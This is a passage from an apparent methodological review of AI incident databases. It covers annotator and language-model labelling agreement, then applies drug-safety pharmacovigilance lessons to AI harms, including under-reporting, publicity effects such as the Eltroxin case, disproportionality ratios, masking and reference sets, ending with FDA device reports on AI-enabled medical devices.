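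This comparison favours the model, because a consensus contains fewer random mistakes than one expert's labels. Suppose three experts each label 80% of incidents correctly on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of incidents, while the majority of the three is right about 90% of the time. A model that is right only about 73% of the time would agree with that majority on 68% of incidents, as often as two experts agree with each other, even though it makes more mistakes than any of them.

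A fairer test would compare the model and one expert, each separately, with the consensus of other experts. It would also report results for each label separately, because a model could be excellent at choosing a risk domain but poor at recognising the few catastrophic incidents.

The other studies have mixed results. In Mengesha and colleagues' study, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with one another on both monitoring questions. But they tested one model in one run and describe the result as a sanity check. In the chatbot test, the model had a kappa of exactly 1.00 with one rater, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this person may have seen the model's answers. Leaving that rater out lowers the model's average kappa from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the 0.68 between people.

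Popchanovska and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini, and they conclude that its labels are good enough for analysing thousands of records. The model may have made fewer random mistakes than the annotators. But the design also gave it an advantage, because the annotators read only lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the articles, not the articles themselves, and it had also helped to draft the categories. If it missed a lawsuit or described an apology as an investigation, the annotators would probably repeat the error.

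A separate check suggests how often this happened. Claude Opus 5.5 compared 375 of the extracted statements with the articles and judged 86.7% of them faithful. Most of the others left out a qualification or the source of a claim. If an article reported that a company "says it has fixed" a fault, the extracted statement might be that the company fixed it. Everyone who labelled that statement could agree that the company had fixed the fault, even if it hadn't.

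ChatGPT did worse than human coders in Bieringer and colleagues' test, with a Jaccard index of about 0.55 compared with 0.71 between people. The researchers recommend using language models only to support human coders. But the human coders in the test had helped write the form, and newer models might do better.

Two models can also agree because they share a weakness. If both were trained on similar text, they may both attribute a Tesla crash to the car's driver-assistance software without evidence. Running one model twice is an even weaker check, since it mainly shows whether the model is consistent.

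Consistent mistakes are especially harmful in a large database. If human coders confuse two categories at random, their errors partly cancel out when they move as many incidents in one direction as in the other. A model that always makes the same confusion will shift the totals in the same direction, and adding more incidents won't correct this.

### How disagreement weakens a test

Random coding errors can make a good score look mediocre, and a standard formula shows by how much. If both the score and the incident ratings contain such errors, the correlation we should expect to see is:

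observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences rather than random error. Suppose that the true correlation between a score and the harm is 0.60, and that the two reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.80. The expected correlation is:

0.60 × √(0.67 × 0.80) = 0.44

The score would appear to explain about 19% of the variation in harm instead of 36%. With a conventional statistical test, a researcher would need about 39 incidents instead of about 20 to have an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. Even a score whose true correlation with harm was perfect would show an observed correlation of only 0.73.

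Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but the result depends on accurate reliability estimates. The formula is meant for numerical ratings, so an alpha of 0.67 for choosing between categories is only a rough substitute for the reliability it requires. If coders make the same mistakes, their agreement will overstate the reliability and the correction will be too small.

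The formula assumes that errors in the score and errors in the ratings are unrelated. If an alarming news story raises both the score and the ratings, the observed correlation could be higher than the true one. This can happen even when coders agree well. It also means that disagreement between coders doesn't always explain a weak correlation.

Coding errors affect frequencies differently. In the earlier example, 2% of incidents truly match a question. Coders who recognise 90% of those matches and wrongly accept 5% of the other incidents will mark 6.7% of all incidents as matches, more than three times the true number. A score that predicted the correct frequency would then look far too low. Averaging the two coders' counts would not fix this, because both counts are too high.

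### Agreement on an incomplete account

Before anyone labels an incident, an editor has to decide what counts as one. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and also when the harm ended, because some families lost their children to foster care. An editor could create one record for the whole scandal or one for each family. The agreement studies don't test this decision, because their coders receive incidents that someone else has already separated.

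Coders also depend on what the reports contain. In 112 of the 1,331 incidents involving children, the reports did not support any category of harm to the individual. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article per incident, usually the first in the database's list, so their annotators would have missed later corrections or court findings.

Missing information about causes is particularly hard to recover. AIID's editors ask whether a harm would have happened without the AI, but Paeth and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't know the answer. Even a developer may lack the necessary logs, or someone may have destroyed them.

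Suppose a news story about the bag of chips reports that the software raised an alarm but doesn't mention whether anyone reviewed it. Two coders would probably agree that a software error led to the handcuffing. If a log later showed that a security guard had dismissed the alarm but nobody had told the police, the coders' kappa would not change, even though both had missed the failure that mattered most.

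Taxonomies can make such gaps visible. Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy mark each label as known or potential, save the passage that supports it, and explain their reasoning. Editors can then change a label when new evidence appears. Researchers can also repeat a test using only the known labels, although this would favour harms that journalists and investigators describe in detail.

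Giving coders different sources for the same incident would show how much press accounts leave out. For a self-driving car crash, one coder could use news stories and another the company's report to the regulator. If coders agreed on the cause in 90% of crashes when both read the same news story, but in only 60% when one read the company's report instead, most of the disagreement in the second case would come from the sources rather than the coders.

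## What drug-safety reports can and cannot show

People who classify AI incidents usually depend on someone else's account of what went wrong. Drug regulators have worked with similar evidence since the 1960s. They collect spontaneous reports, which patients, doctors and companies send in when they suspect a medicine has caused harm. Unlike the editors of AI incident databases, regulators can often check the reports against medical records, sales figures and laboratory tests.

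### Who reports, and what regulators receive

Regulators set a low bar for reporting. In EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), the European Medicines Agency asks people to report any suspected side effect, even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it or the package leaflet already lists it. Four of the main systems are:

- the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)
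- EudraVigilance, which covers the European Union
- the Yellow Card scheme in the UK
- VigiBase, in which the World Health Organization combines reports from more than 100 countries.

In the US, drug manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, while patients and health professionals can choose whether to report. Other countries have stricter rules for professionals. French doctors have had a legal duty to report since 1984, according to *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*, but EU law did not require every member state to accept reports from patients until 2012.

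A typical report gives the patient's age and sex, the suspected drug, any other drugs the patient was taking, the symptoms, when they began and how the case ended. Staff then translate the symptoms into standard terms from a medical dictionary called MedDRA, so that "itchy skin" and "pruritus" count as the same reaction. One report can list several reactions. Between 1967 and 2024 the Yellow Card scheme received 3,226 reports about the thyroid drug levothyroxine, which listed 14,663 reactions, according to *Risk of Death and Adverse Effects in Patients on Liothyronine*.

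The FDA launched AEMS on 11 March 2026 to replace FAERS, the database that most American drug-safety research had used, and the agency's separate systems for vaccines, medical devices, food and tobacco. According to the FDA (2026), the old systems took in about 6 million reports a year. The agency now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. This makes them easier to find but doesn't change who sends them or how reliable they are.

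Before using AEMS, visitors must accept a disclaimer, which the law firm Reed Smith reproduces. Under its terms, the reports alone cannot be used to establish how often a reaction occurs, judge whether it has become more common, or compare its frequency between products. The FDA gives two reasons, under-reporting and a lack of information about how many people use each drug. In the terms used for AI incidents, the reporting probability and the exposure are unknown. Most tests of an AI risk score require these same three uses, which correspond to checking a stated probability, a forecast trend and a ranking.

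### How much goes unreported

Researchers measure under-reporting by monitoring a group of patients closely, counting their drug reactions, and checking how many were reported to the official system. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review collected 43 such estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. In the median estimate, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*.

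The share of reactions that go unreported varies by drug, so regulators cannot multiply every count by the same number. The right multiplier is about 6 when 82% of reactions go unreported, about 17 when 94% do, and 50 when 98% do. If two drugs have 100 reports each, one could therefore have caused about 560 reactions and the other 5,000.

Severe reactions are more likely to be reported, but many still go unreported. Hazell and Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 85% for specific serious reactions to particular drugs. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and only 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. The reporting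 rates for these similar harms differ by a factor of 18, although staff at a single centre may be unusually diligent.

Some health professionals don't report because they never suspect the drug. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* describes a survey of 132 health professionals, 50 of whom admitted they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. Of the 55 who had never reported a reaction, 43 said they would have if they had noticed one. Reminding these 43 of their duty to report would achieve little, since they think they have had nothing to report.

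### The peak after launch

Reports about a new drug often increase for about two years and then decline, a pattern called the Weber effect. The usual explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and lose interest once its side effects are familiar. If so, the number of reports can fall without the drug becoming safer.

Not every drug follows the pattern. *Diverging Safety Signals* examined EU reports on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports about nusinersen peaked at the end of its second year, as the Weber effect predicts. The other two drugs showed no such peak, and reports about one of them, risdiplam, kept rising.

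Even when reports peak, the cause can be hard to identify. The number of patients taking the drug may have changed, and researchers often don't know that number. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* used the amount of each drug shipped as a substitute.

Reports may also decline because the risk itself has fallen. When the arthritis drug iguratimod went on sale in Japan, the manufacturer followed every patient who took it rather than relying on spontaneous reports. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures for reducing the incidence of adverse drug reactions* found that reactions were most frequent immediately after launch and declined after the company introduced safety measures. The decline did not track the number of patients on treatment. In a database of spontaneous reports, this improvement would look much like doctors losing interest in reporting.

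Changes in reporting rules can have similar effects. Reports about ADHD drugs in Germany rose between 2017 and 2018, probably because new EU rules required companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions, according to *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions of ADHD medications*. Reports fell between 2021 and 2022, perhaps because people were focusing on reactions to COVID-19 vaccines.

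### Eltroxin in New Zealand

The effect of publicity is clearest in the case of Eltroxin, a brand of levothyroxine. About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking thyroid hormone replacement in 2007, and Eltroxin was the only brand the government funded. That year the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, moved production from Canada to Germany and changed the tablet's inactive ingredients, size and markings, but not its active ingredient.

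New Zealand's Centre for Adverse Reactions Monitoring (CARM) had received 14 reports about Eltroxin between 1973 and the change in the drug's formulation. In the 18 months after the change, it received more than 1,400. Most of the increase followed news coverage that began in mid-June 2008. Of the 663 reports CARM had by the end of August, 622 arrived after the coverage began, according to its analysis in *The Eltroxin formulation change*, from the country's medicines regulator, Medsafe. Monthly reports peaked at 492 in September and fell to 21 in November, after officials announced an alternative brand.

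Reports were also more common in regions where the media covered the story more. Auckland, which had less coverage, had 31% of the population but only 16% of the reports. Bay of Plenty, Canterbury and Southland, where local newspapers covered the story extensively, had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports. That is about 3.6 times as many reports per person as in Auckland, although the whole country was getting the same tablets.

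In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared symptom reports from the month before each of three television stories with those from the month after.

| Television story | Median daily reports before | Median daily reports after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 |

The increases after the first two stories were statistically significant, but the increase after the third was not. Faasse and colleagues also tracked reports of seven symptoms that the stories mentioned. After the first story, reports of these symptoms increased more than reports overall. After the second, only reports of the symptoms mentioned on television increased significantly. This suggests that the coverage influenced which symptoms people reported as well as how many people made reports.

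A similar episode followed in 2018, after New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found an average of 6 reports a month before any coverage, 25.5 after newspaper articles and 79.25 during the months of television coverage. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. But reports of dizziness, which the stories didn't mention, also rose, from 0.2 to 7, so part of the effect was probably a greater willingness to report anything. One of the television stories announced that more than 200 people had reported reactions, which could prompt still more reports.

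### Whether the tablets were at fault

Faasse and colleagues regard the Eltroxin episode as a health scare in which many patients had ordinary symptoms, such as headaches and tiredness, and blamed the new tablets after hearing about them on the news. Expecting a side effect can also cause real symptoms (the nocebo effect). Laboratory tests support this explanation, because the new tablets had the listed ingredients and the same amount of hormone as the old ones. By June 2009, about 80% of patients on thyroid replacement were taking the new formulation, but reports had fallen almost to their old level.

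Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) offer the opposite interpretation in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*. They argue that people normally report too few drug reactions and that the publicity corrected this. CARM also thought the problem was real. Patients described their symptoms in their own words rather than repeating phrases from the news. In 92 reports, patients improved after stopping the new tablets or changing to another product, and in 30 the symptoms came back when patients took the tablets again.

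Both interpretations may be partly right. Regulators test whether two versions of a drug are equivalent by comparing group averages, so individuals can still absorb more or less of the new version. Levothyroxine needs precise dosing, and Medsafe's *Eltroxin Formulation Change* accepts that a small number of patients will notice a difference. If 5% did, that would be 3,500 people, more than twice the number of reports. The total is therefore compatible with a real problem, but a change in dose wouldn't easily explain the many reports of eye pain. Reports of symptoms mentioned on television are also ambiguous, because a viewer could have recognised a genuine reaction or blamed the tablets for an unrelated complaint.

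### Judging a single case

To decide whether a drug caused a reaction, an assessor looks at what happened when the patient stopped taking it (dechallenge) and started again (rechallenge). The Naranjo scale turns this judgment into a score based on ten questions. A reaction gets 2 points if it began after the patient took the drug, 1 if it improved when they stopped and 2 if it returned when they restarted. It gets 2 more if nothing else could explain it, but loses 1 if something else could. Other questions cover earlier reports, the dose and the patient's response to a placebo. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful".

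Suppose a patient gets a rash after starting the new Eltroxin, and the rash clears when she stops taking it and returns when she restarts. Her case would score 5 points, which is rated "probable". If she had also changed her soap, the case would lose a point and be rated only "possible".

The WHO-UMC system, developed by the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, uses broadly similar evidence but doesn't assign points. The assessor chooses between "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", or uses one of two other categories if the case needs more information or can't be assessed. "Certain" requires plausible timing, a convincing response to stopping the drug and no other likely explanation.

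Neither method fully rules out the effect of expectation. A patient who believes a tablet is harmful may feel better after stopping it and worse after restarting it. Expectation is less likely to cause a rash or an abnormal blood test than a headache, so those are stronger evidence. Few of the Eltroxin reports included blood tests.

Trained assessors also disagree. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators applied the newer Liverpool tool to 37 published case reports. Their overall kappa was 0.43, and the kappas for pairs of investigators ranged from 0.31 to 0.96. They chose "definite" in 21% of their assessments, whereas the doctors who wrote up the cases had used the Naranjo scale and chosen it for only 3 of the 37 (8%). Published case reports are usually more detailed than spontaneous reports, so agreement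 on spontaneous reports could well be lower.

### From suspicion to test

Because of these weaknesses, regulators use spontaneous reports to raise hypotheses and other data to test them. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of possible new risks found in its reports, but a listing doesn't mean the agency has concluded that the drug caused the harm. According to *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from the US government research centre NCATS, reviewers evaluate potential concerns further, and the FDA may then change the drug's label, restrict its use or, in rare cases, withdraw it.

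Levothyroxine shows why the second stage is necessary. In the UK, reports of concerns about the quality and consistency of levothyroxine tablets increased over about five years. The regulator, the MHRA, began a review in January 2011 (MHRA, *Levothyroxine Drug Products*, 2013). It also suspended the licence for Teva's 100-microgram tablet. The tablet wasn't equivalent to other versions, and an investigation found that this was probably because the manufacturer had changed the grade or source of some ingredients (MHRA, *Suspension of the Teva marketing authorisation for Levothyroxine 100 microgram tablets*).

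The complaints in the UK and New Zealand were similar and about the same drug, but testing found a likely fault in Teva's product and none in the Eltroxin tablets. In France, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, mostly after a new formula of the levothyroxine brand Levothyrox went on sale. That was 42% of all the adverse effects collected in the country that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, but researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation and couldn't find one. The number of reports was therefore a poor guide to whether the tablets were faulty.

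Laboratory tests can show what is in a tablet but not how patients respond to it. A cohort study could follow everyone who switched to a new formulation and compare their blood tests and hospital visits with those of people who stayed on the old one. Because the study would include patients who had no problems, it could measure how often problems occur. A randomised trial could assign patients to old or new tablets that look identical. If the headaches were due to expectation, they should be about equally common in both groups.

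### What AI incident records lack

AI incident databases that rely on the press share the weaknesses of spontaneous drug-safety reports but lack much of the supporting information. General practitioners, pharmacists and hospitals sent 153 of the first 294 reports (52%) about the new Eltroxin. They could examine patients, check earlier test results and order new tests. A journalist who writes about a harmful chatbot conversation may have only screenshots, and the volunteer who submits the article to a database usually has only the article.

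AI incidents are also harder to link to a specific product. Medsafe knew when each Eltroxin formulation was approved and could obtain details of every batch. A news story may refer only to "ChatGPT", although OpenAI has changed the underlying model several times. After a new Eltroxin formulation arrived in Israel in 2011, health professionals saw patients with symptoms but didn't connect them to the tablets, because nobody had told them about the change. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* notes that only some of the cases reached the health ministry. Someone harmed by a chatbot after an unannounced update could also easily miss the connection.

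Sales figures can be used to measure under-reporting as well as exposure. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions found by actively monitoring patients. An AI company could do something similar by checking a random sample of conversations for harm and comparing the result with the complaints it receives. Outside researchers usually have neither the conversations nor the number of users.

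The FDA receives more than two million reports about drugs and biological products each year, but it won't compare the safety of two drugs using these reports alone. So it is hard to justify ranking two AI systems by a few dozen news stories. A better use of those stories is to identify failures worth testing.

Such tests can be easier for AI than for medicine. A doctor may be unwilling to give a patient a drug that seems to have harmed them, but a developer can rerun a harmful conversation 1,000 times on the old version of a model and 1,000 times on the new one. If the harmful reply appears 3 times on the old version and 60 times on the new one, the update very likely caused the increase. The developer can do this only if it kept the old version and the full conversation, including any hidden instructions. The test also measures only how often the model gives the reply. The developer would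 still have to follow the people who receive the reply to find out how often it hurts someone.

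## Drug-safety statistics applied to AI incidents

Spontaneous reports can show whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports, but not how often the drug causes that harm. If 15% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 5% of the reports about all other drugs, regulators have a reason to look more closely. Drug-safety researchers call this pattern disproportionality. Measuring it doesn't require sales figures, which makes it attractive for AI incident databases, since they rarely have usage data.

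### Two ratios from one table

The calculation sorts every report in a database into four groups:

| | Harm of interest | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b |
| All other products | c | d |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the most common measures. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares two shares, and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares two odds:

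PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

A ratio of 1 means the harm is no more prominent in this product's reports than in the rest of the database. Analysts commonly flag a product-harm pair if it has at least three reports and the ratio's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1.

Suppose an AI incident database holds 2,000 reports. One chatbot has 30 reports of self-harm and 170 of other harms, while all other systems together have 100 of self-harm and 1,700 of other harms. Self-harm makes up 15% of the chatbot's reports and 5.6% of the others, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 2.7. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) is (30 × 1,700) / (170 × 100), or 3.0. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 4.6, entirely above 1, so an analyst would flag the chatbot for self-harm.

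### Which reporting biases cancel out

The table below shows what happens to the two ratios when the reports change.

| Change | a | b | c | d | PRR | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 170 | 100 | 1,700 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| All reports about this chatbot double | 60 | 340 | 100 | 1,700 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Self-harm reports double for every system | 60 | 170 | 200 | 1,700 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Self-harm reports double for this chatbot alone | 60 | 170 | 100 | 1,700 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
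| This chatbot's other reports halve | 30 | 85 | 100 | 1,700 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

If the chatbot gains twice as many users, or its users become twice as willing to report any problem, both of its counts double and the ROR stays at 3.0. If publicity about chatbots and suicide doubles self-harm reports for every system, the ROR also stays at 3.0. The method therefore removes two large problems with raw counts, which are unequal exposure between products and unequal reporting between types of harm.

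But the ROR doesn't remove the bias that follows a scandal. If the press covers one teenager's death after conversations with this chatbot, people may report more of its other self-harm cases but no more of other systems' cases. If its self-harm reports double, the ROR rises from 3.0 to 6.0, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before. Publicity can also affect similar products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn, reports of muscle breakdown increased for other statins. If self-harm reports doubled for this chatbot and rose by half for the other systems, the ROR would be 4.0. Cutroneo and colleagues suggest tracking the ratio over time. A ratio that was already 3.0 before the first news story is better evidence than one that rose afterwards.

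The ROR also rises to 6.0 if the developer fixes half of the chatbot's other failures and does nothing about self-harm. The chatbot is then safer overall, but self-harm makes up a larger share of its remaining failures. Conversely, a system that caused ten times as much of every harm as its competitors would have an ROR of about 1 for each harm. Disproportionality describes the mix of harms a system causes, so it could support the claim that self-harm is unusually prominent among one chatbot's harms, but not that this chatbot is more dangerous than another.

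Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of two drugs. They also report that studies have found only weak to moderate correlations between the ratios and relative risks from trials and observational research. One study found a significant correlation across 15 drugs and reactions, but *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (2024) points out that the study's researchers had picked cases where the evidence was already strong enough for European regulators to act.

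### Small counts

Ratios based on a few reports are unstable. If we expect 0.1 reports of some harm and one is filed, the observed count is ten times the expected count, but a single report is weak evidence. Bayesian measures reduce this instability by pulling ratios towards 1, most strongly when counts are small.

The information component (IC) compares the observed count with the count we would expect if the product and the harm were unrelated:

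IC = log₂(observed / expected), where expected = (a + b) × (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

For the chatbot, the expected count is 200 × 130 / 2,000, or 13. The observed count is 30, so the IC is about 1.2. An IC of 0 means no association, and each additional point means the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles. A common version adds 0.5 to both counts. One report against an expected 0.1 then gives a ratio of 2.5 instead of 10, while 100 reports against an expected 10 give 9.6.

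The FDA's main method produces the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). It also compares observed with expected counts, but it shrinks each ratio by an amount based on the spread of ratios across the whole database. Analysts usually flag a result if the lower end of its 90% interval is at least 2.

Shrinkage helps prevent false alarms from chance, which matters for AI because most systems have few records. Suppose a system has 20 of the 1,700 incidents in a database, and a harm accounts for 5% of all incidents. We would expect one of the system's 20 incidents to involve that harm. If three did, the reporting odds ratio (ROR) would be 3.4, but its confidence interval would run from just under 1 to about 12. Pooling databases gives larger counts, but one source can dominate the result. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes 1,331 incidents, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor.

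Shrinkage also does not correct for publicity or duplicates. If half of the chatbot's 30 self-harm reports were duplicates, its true ROR would be 1.5 instead of 3.0.

### The comparison group and masking

The ratios also depend on what "all other systems" includes. An AI incident database includes reports about driverless cars and facial-recognition software, which are unlikely to encourage self-harm, so almost any chatbot will have a high ratio for self-harm when compared with them. Suppose that 600 of the 1,800 other reports concern rival chatbots, and that these include 90 of the 100 self-harm reports. Compared only with its rivals, the chatbot has an ROR of (30 × 510) / (170 × 90), which is 1.0.

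Both results are correct. Self-harm is more prominent for this chatbot than for AI in general, but no more prominent than for other chatbots. Comparing a product only with similar products can hide a problem they share. For example, many cancer drugs damage the heart, so an analyst who compares one of them only with other cancer drugs may miss the damage. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the full database and using narrower groups as a check.

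Differences between users can also distort the ratio. Diabetes itself raises the risk of pancreatitis, so pancreatitis may look like a side effect of diabetes drugs. Similarly, a chatbot designed for emotional support will attract more people who are already thinking about suicide. It could have more self-harm reports than a coding assistant even if it responded better to every user.

Masking occurs when one heavily reported product raises the expected count for other products. Suppose a scandal about a rival chatbot adds 400 self-harm reports and 100 other reports to the database. The comparison group now has 500 self-harm reports and 1,800 others, and our chatbot's ROR falls from 3.0 to 0.6. The warning disappears although nothing about our chatbot has changed. Removing the rival's new reports restores the warning.

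*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) shows how researchers check for masking. Methylphenidate accounted for 51.3% of the reports in the study's comparison pool and had no strong signals. It still had none when the researchers compared it with all children's drug reports, so masking probably wasn't the reason. According to the study, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. AI incident databases are much smaller, so a single scandal could have a larger effect.

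### Testing the method against known answers

Drug-safety researchers test disproportionality on reference sets, which list pairs of drugs and harms. Some pairs are known to be true, meaning that the drug causes the harm, and others are believed to be false. A good method should flag the true pairs but not the false ones.

The best-known set comes from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP). It has 165 true and 234 false pairs, covering 181 drugs and four harms: heart attack, stomach or upper-intestinal bleeding, acute liver injury, and acute kidney injury. Its compilers used drug labels and a systematic literature review. A European project, EU-ADR, built a smaller set with 44 true and 50 false pairs covering ten harms, according to *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment*.

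*Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* (Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested the OMOP pairs on more than 21 million reports in VigiBase. Its main analysis with the ROR missed 59 of the 165 true pairs (35.7%) and flagged 17 of the 234 false ones (7.3%). The IC missed 60 true pairs and flagged 16 false ones.

Those error rates would be a bigger problem in routine use, because true pairs make up 41% of the OMOP set but probably a much smaller share of all possible pairs. If 2% of 10,000 pairs were true, the same method would flag about 129 true pairs and 712 false ones, so about one flag in seven would be correct.

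Khouri and colleagues also ran the analysis in six other ways, such as using only serious cases or only reports from the US. For about 60% of the pairs, some analyses raised a flag and others didn't. Comparing each drug only with others in its therapeutic area raised the share of missed true pairs to 52.1%. Counting every drug a patient was taking, not just the suspects, lowered that share to 24.2% but flagged 37.6% of the false pairs. The median number of analyses that flagged a pair was five out of seven for true pairs and zero for false ones.

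### Criticisms of the reference sets

Showing that a drug does not cause a harm is difficult. The OMOP set selects its false pairs by a lack of evidence that the drug causes the harm, according to *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge* (2025), but it may be that nobody has looked. Khouri and colleagues cite work by Hauben and others suggesting that a small share of the false pairs are really true, in which case a method that correctly flags one of them is marked wrong.

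The true pairs have a different weakness, because most were well known when researchers tested the methods. Doctors who have read about a side effect are more likely to report it, which makes the test too easy. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues, 2014) addressed this by using 62 reactions that the FDA added to drug labels in 2013, plus 75 false pairs. It measured how well the FDA's reports had distinguished the two groups in earlier years. With data up to the third quarter of 2013, a randomly chosen true pair had an 81% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen false one. The chance was 77% with data up to the end of 2011, and only 70% with data up to the end of 2007, when a warning would have been most useful.

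Even this test isn't fully independent, because the FDA bases label changes partly on spontaneous reports. EU-ADR has a similar problem when it is used to test methods that search the medical literature, because its compilers selected test cases from MEDLINE abstracts. *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* (2016) therefore preferred the OMOP set for testing a method that uses MEDLINE.

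Large healthcare databases include patients who had no side effects, but using them does not guarantee better results. *Methods for drug safety signal detection* (2022) lists tests of several methods on health records. The methods' chance of ranking a true drug and side-effect pair above a false one ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 81%.

### Negative controls and empirical calibration

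Pairs believed to be false are also called negative controls, and they can reveal bias as well as false alarms. Since the drug doesn't cause the harm, the ratio should be about 1. If the ratios for 50 negative controls centre on 1.5, something other than the drugs is raising them.

Choosing these controls requires care. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (2025) used 58 negative controls and 104 true pairs. A harm counted as a negative control only if it was missing from the labels of every drug in the same class, because similar drugs often have similar side effects.

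Empirical calibration uses negative controls to correct other results. Suppose that, after allowing for chance, the ratios for the 50 controls centre on 1.5 and 95% of them fall between 0.6 and 3.75. An analyst would divide our chatbot's ROR of 3.0 by 1.5, giving 2.0, and widen its confidence interval to account for the spread among the controls. The interval changes from 1.9–4.6 to about 0.7–5.5, so the result is no longer clear evidence of an unusual problem.

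The correction assumes that the same biases affect the controls and the chatbot. If only this chatbot has been through a scandal, the controls won't show the scandal's effect on reporting, so calibration won't remove it.

### Rules for reporting the results

Because reasonable choices can give opposite answers, a researcher could run several analyses and publish the most alarming one. Khouri and colleagues want researchers to register their plans in advance and publish a set of analyses rather than a single result. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 published studies. It found that many overstated the evidence that a drug caused the harm or used the ratios to compare drugs.

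In response, 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on a guideline called READUS-PV, with 14 items for an article and four more for its abstract. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2024) explains that the guideline covers how to report a study, not how to conduct one. A careless study could therefore follow it and still be wrong, though readers would find the mistakes more easily. According to a commentary, *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025), nobody has yet shown that the guideline reduces false positives.

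A similar checklist for AI incidents would be easy to write. It could cover the database and download date, the definition of the harm, the comparison group, how duplicates were handled, and the dates of major news coverage.

### AI-enabled medical devices

The nearest thing to a drug-safety system for AI is the FDA's reporting system for medical devices. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, including those that use AI. Before AEMS, these reports went into a database called MAUDE.

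Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 MAUDE reports about AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. Important fields were empty more often than in reports about medical devices generally:

| Missing information | AI-enabled devices | Medical devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
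| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the paper's own counts, 610 out of 943, give 65%. Either way, many dates are missing, and without a date an analyst can't tell whether an event came before or after a software update or a news story.

Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports (63%). Babic and colleagues also write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but in their breakdown by product code, the four largest codes account for only 82%. Even 82% makes masking a serious concern. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that the two products are unsafe, because their manufacturers may report more diligently.

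The labels can also be misleading. MAUDE classified two of the 943 events as deaths, but neither report indicated that the device was responsible. Another report listed an injury after heart-scan software missed a problem, but the manufacturer later blamed a human analyst. Meanwhile, a patient-monitoring platform had only two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

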